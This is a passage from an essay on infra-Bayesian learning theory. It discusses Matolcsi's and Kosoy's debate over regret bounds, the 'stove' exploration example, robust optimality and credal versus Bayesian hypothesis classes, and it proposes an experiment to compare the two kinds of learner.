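Matolcsi rejects the remedy because he sees no good way to choose the period over which to average. An environment can alternate runs of zeros and ones, each one bit longer than the last. Half of all bits are then ones in the long run, but for any fixed period, a run of ones eventually fills it and refutes the limit. The learner is left with a worst-case loss of 10 per round, when the actual loss from the ones averages 5.

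Averaging over the learner's whole lifetime avoids this, but the hypothesis then changes with the length of that lifetime, while learnability concerns fixed hypotheses. Matolcsi gives the example of a stove that burns the agent for the first half of the agent's life and then turns things to gold. The agent can test this only by burning its hand for half its life, however long that life is. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, the test would take up only a small fraction of a long enough life.

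This is a good reason not to admit lifetime-dependent hypotheses in general. It is a weaker reason to exclude the family that Matolcsi proposed, in which the limit on other losses doesn't depend on what the agent does. Never touching the stove is the best policy for every c, so the agent has nothing to test. A designer could probably include that family safely, but would need to know in advance which losses to separate from "everything else".

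### Kosoy's replies

In the discussion of the essay, Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and that no agent can learn without exploring. Early chemists playing with their materials may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already seen the stove burn it many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather would remove the guarantee that the agent won't touch the stove.

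Kosoy agreed that a regret bound does not rule out this behaviour, but said that natural algorithms would avoid it. They occasionally pick a plausible hypothesis and follow its best policy, so they touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes it worthwhile. Once the learner in the earlier section on credal hypotheses had adopted "every even bit is 1", it sensibly predicted 1 in every even round. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but a user has to examine the algorithm as well as its regret bound.

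Kosoy then proposed a stronger requirement, that a learner should converge to the robustly optimal policy for the true hypothesis. A policy is robustly optimal for a hypothesis if it is the limit of policies that are best when a little noise is added. She soon withdrew the proposal, because several credal hypotheses can be true at once and often no policy is optimal for all of them.

Kosoy's example has two observations, p (loss 0) and q (loss 1), and two actions, a (loss 0) and b (loss 0.1). If anything may happen, the worst case is that q always appears. The policy "take b after seeing p, and otherwise a" is then as good as always taking a, because p never appears. With noise, p appears occasionally, so only "always take a" is robustly optimal. But under a more specific hypothesis, in which taking b after p leads to another p, taking b after p is the right choice. She concluded tentatively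 that an agent with a rich enough prior may never finish learning that touching the stove is harmful, because there might always be some undiscovered benefit to doing so.

Later work has not settled the matter. *New paper: infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory* announces general regret bounds by Appel and Kosoy, but these still compare the learner with what the true hypothesis guarantees, so a learner can satisfy them while failing to exploit unexplained good luck.

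### The Bayesian with a larger prior

A Bayesian could respond to all these cases by adding hypotheses. To represent "every even bit is 1", she would treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. A rival hypothesis that predicts the odd bits better could then win, as in the earlier example with every third bit. A credal hypothesis avoids this problem, but the learner doesn't benefit if the bits the hypothesis leaves open turn out to be predictable.

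Both learners have to choose a class of hypotheses, and both may put weights on its members. They also share some protections. Suppose that actions don't affect the bits under any credal hypothesis, and that one of the hypotheses is a single distribution that gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Then the best policy under a prior over these hypotheses never takes Y, because replacing Y with X can't raise the worst-case cost under any hypothesis and lowers the cost under that single distribution.

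Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree mainly about how much detail the hypothesis class needs. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian with limited computing power must assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false, while a credal learner need only assume that the universe has some useful properties that are simple and easy to compute. She considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable, citing the success of deep learning across many domains. In the comments on his introduction, Matolcsi agrees that credal hypotheses need less detail than full descriptions, but he suspects that they would still need an unfeasible amount for an agent to do well, and that worst-case choice is needlessly pessimistic. The square-free sequence gives some support to each of them, since one true hypothesis needs billions of states and another only needs to count ones.

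Experiments could help to decide between them. In a fair test, a Bayesian and a credal learner would have the same computing time and memory, and their designers would fix both classes and all the weights before seeing the environments. The environments should lie outside both classes, unlike the worlds in Aryal and colleagues' trap experiment. They should contain some regularities that both learners can represent and a remainder that neither can. That remainder should sometimes be hostile, sometimes harmless and sometimes unexpectedly favourable.

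The main measurements would be total reward and how often each learner acts against a regularity it has already seen many times. Kosoy's view would gain support if a learner with a small credal class kept acting on regularities that the Bayesian learner stopped following, and gave up little reward when the rest of the environment was harmless. Matolcsi's doubts would be justified if the credal learner needed about as much detail as the Bayesian to do equally well.
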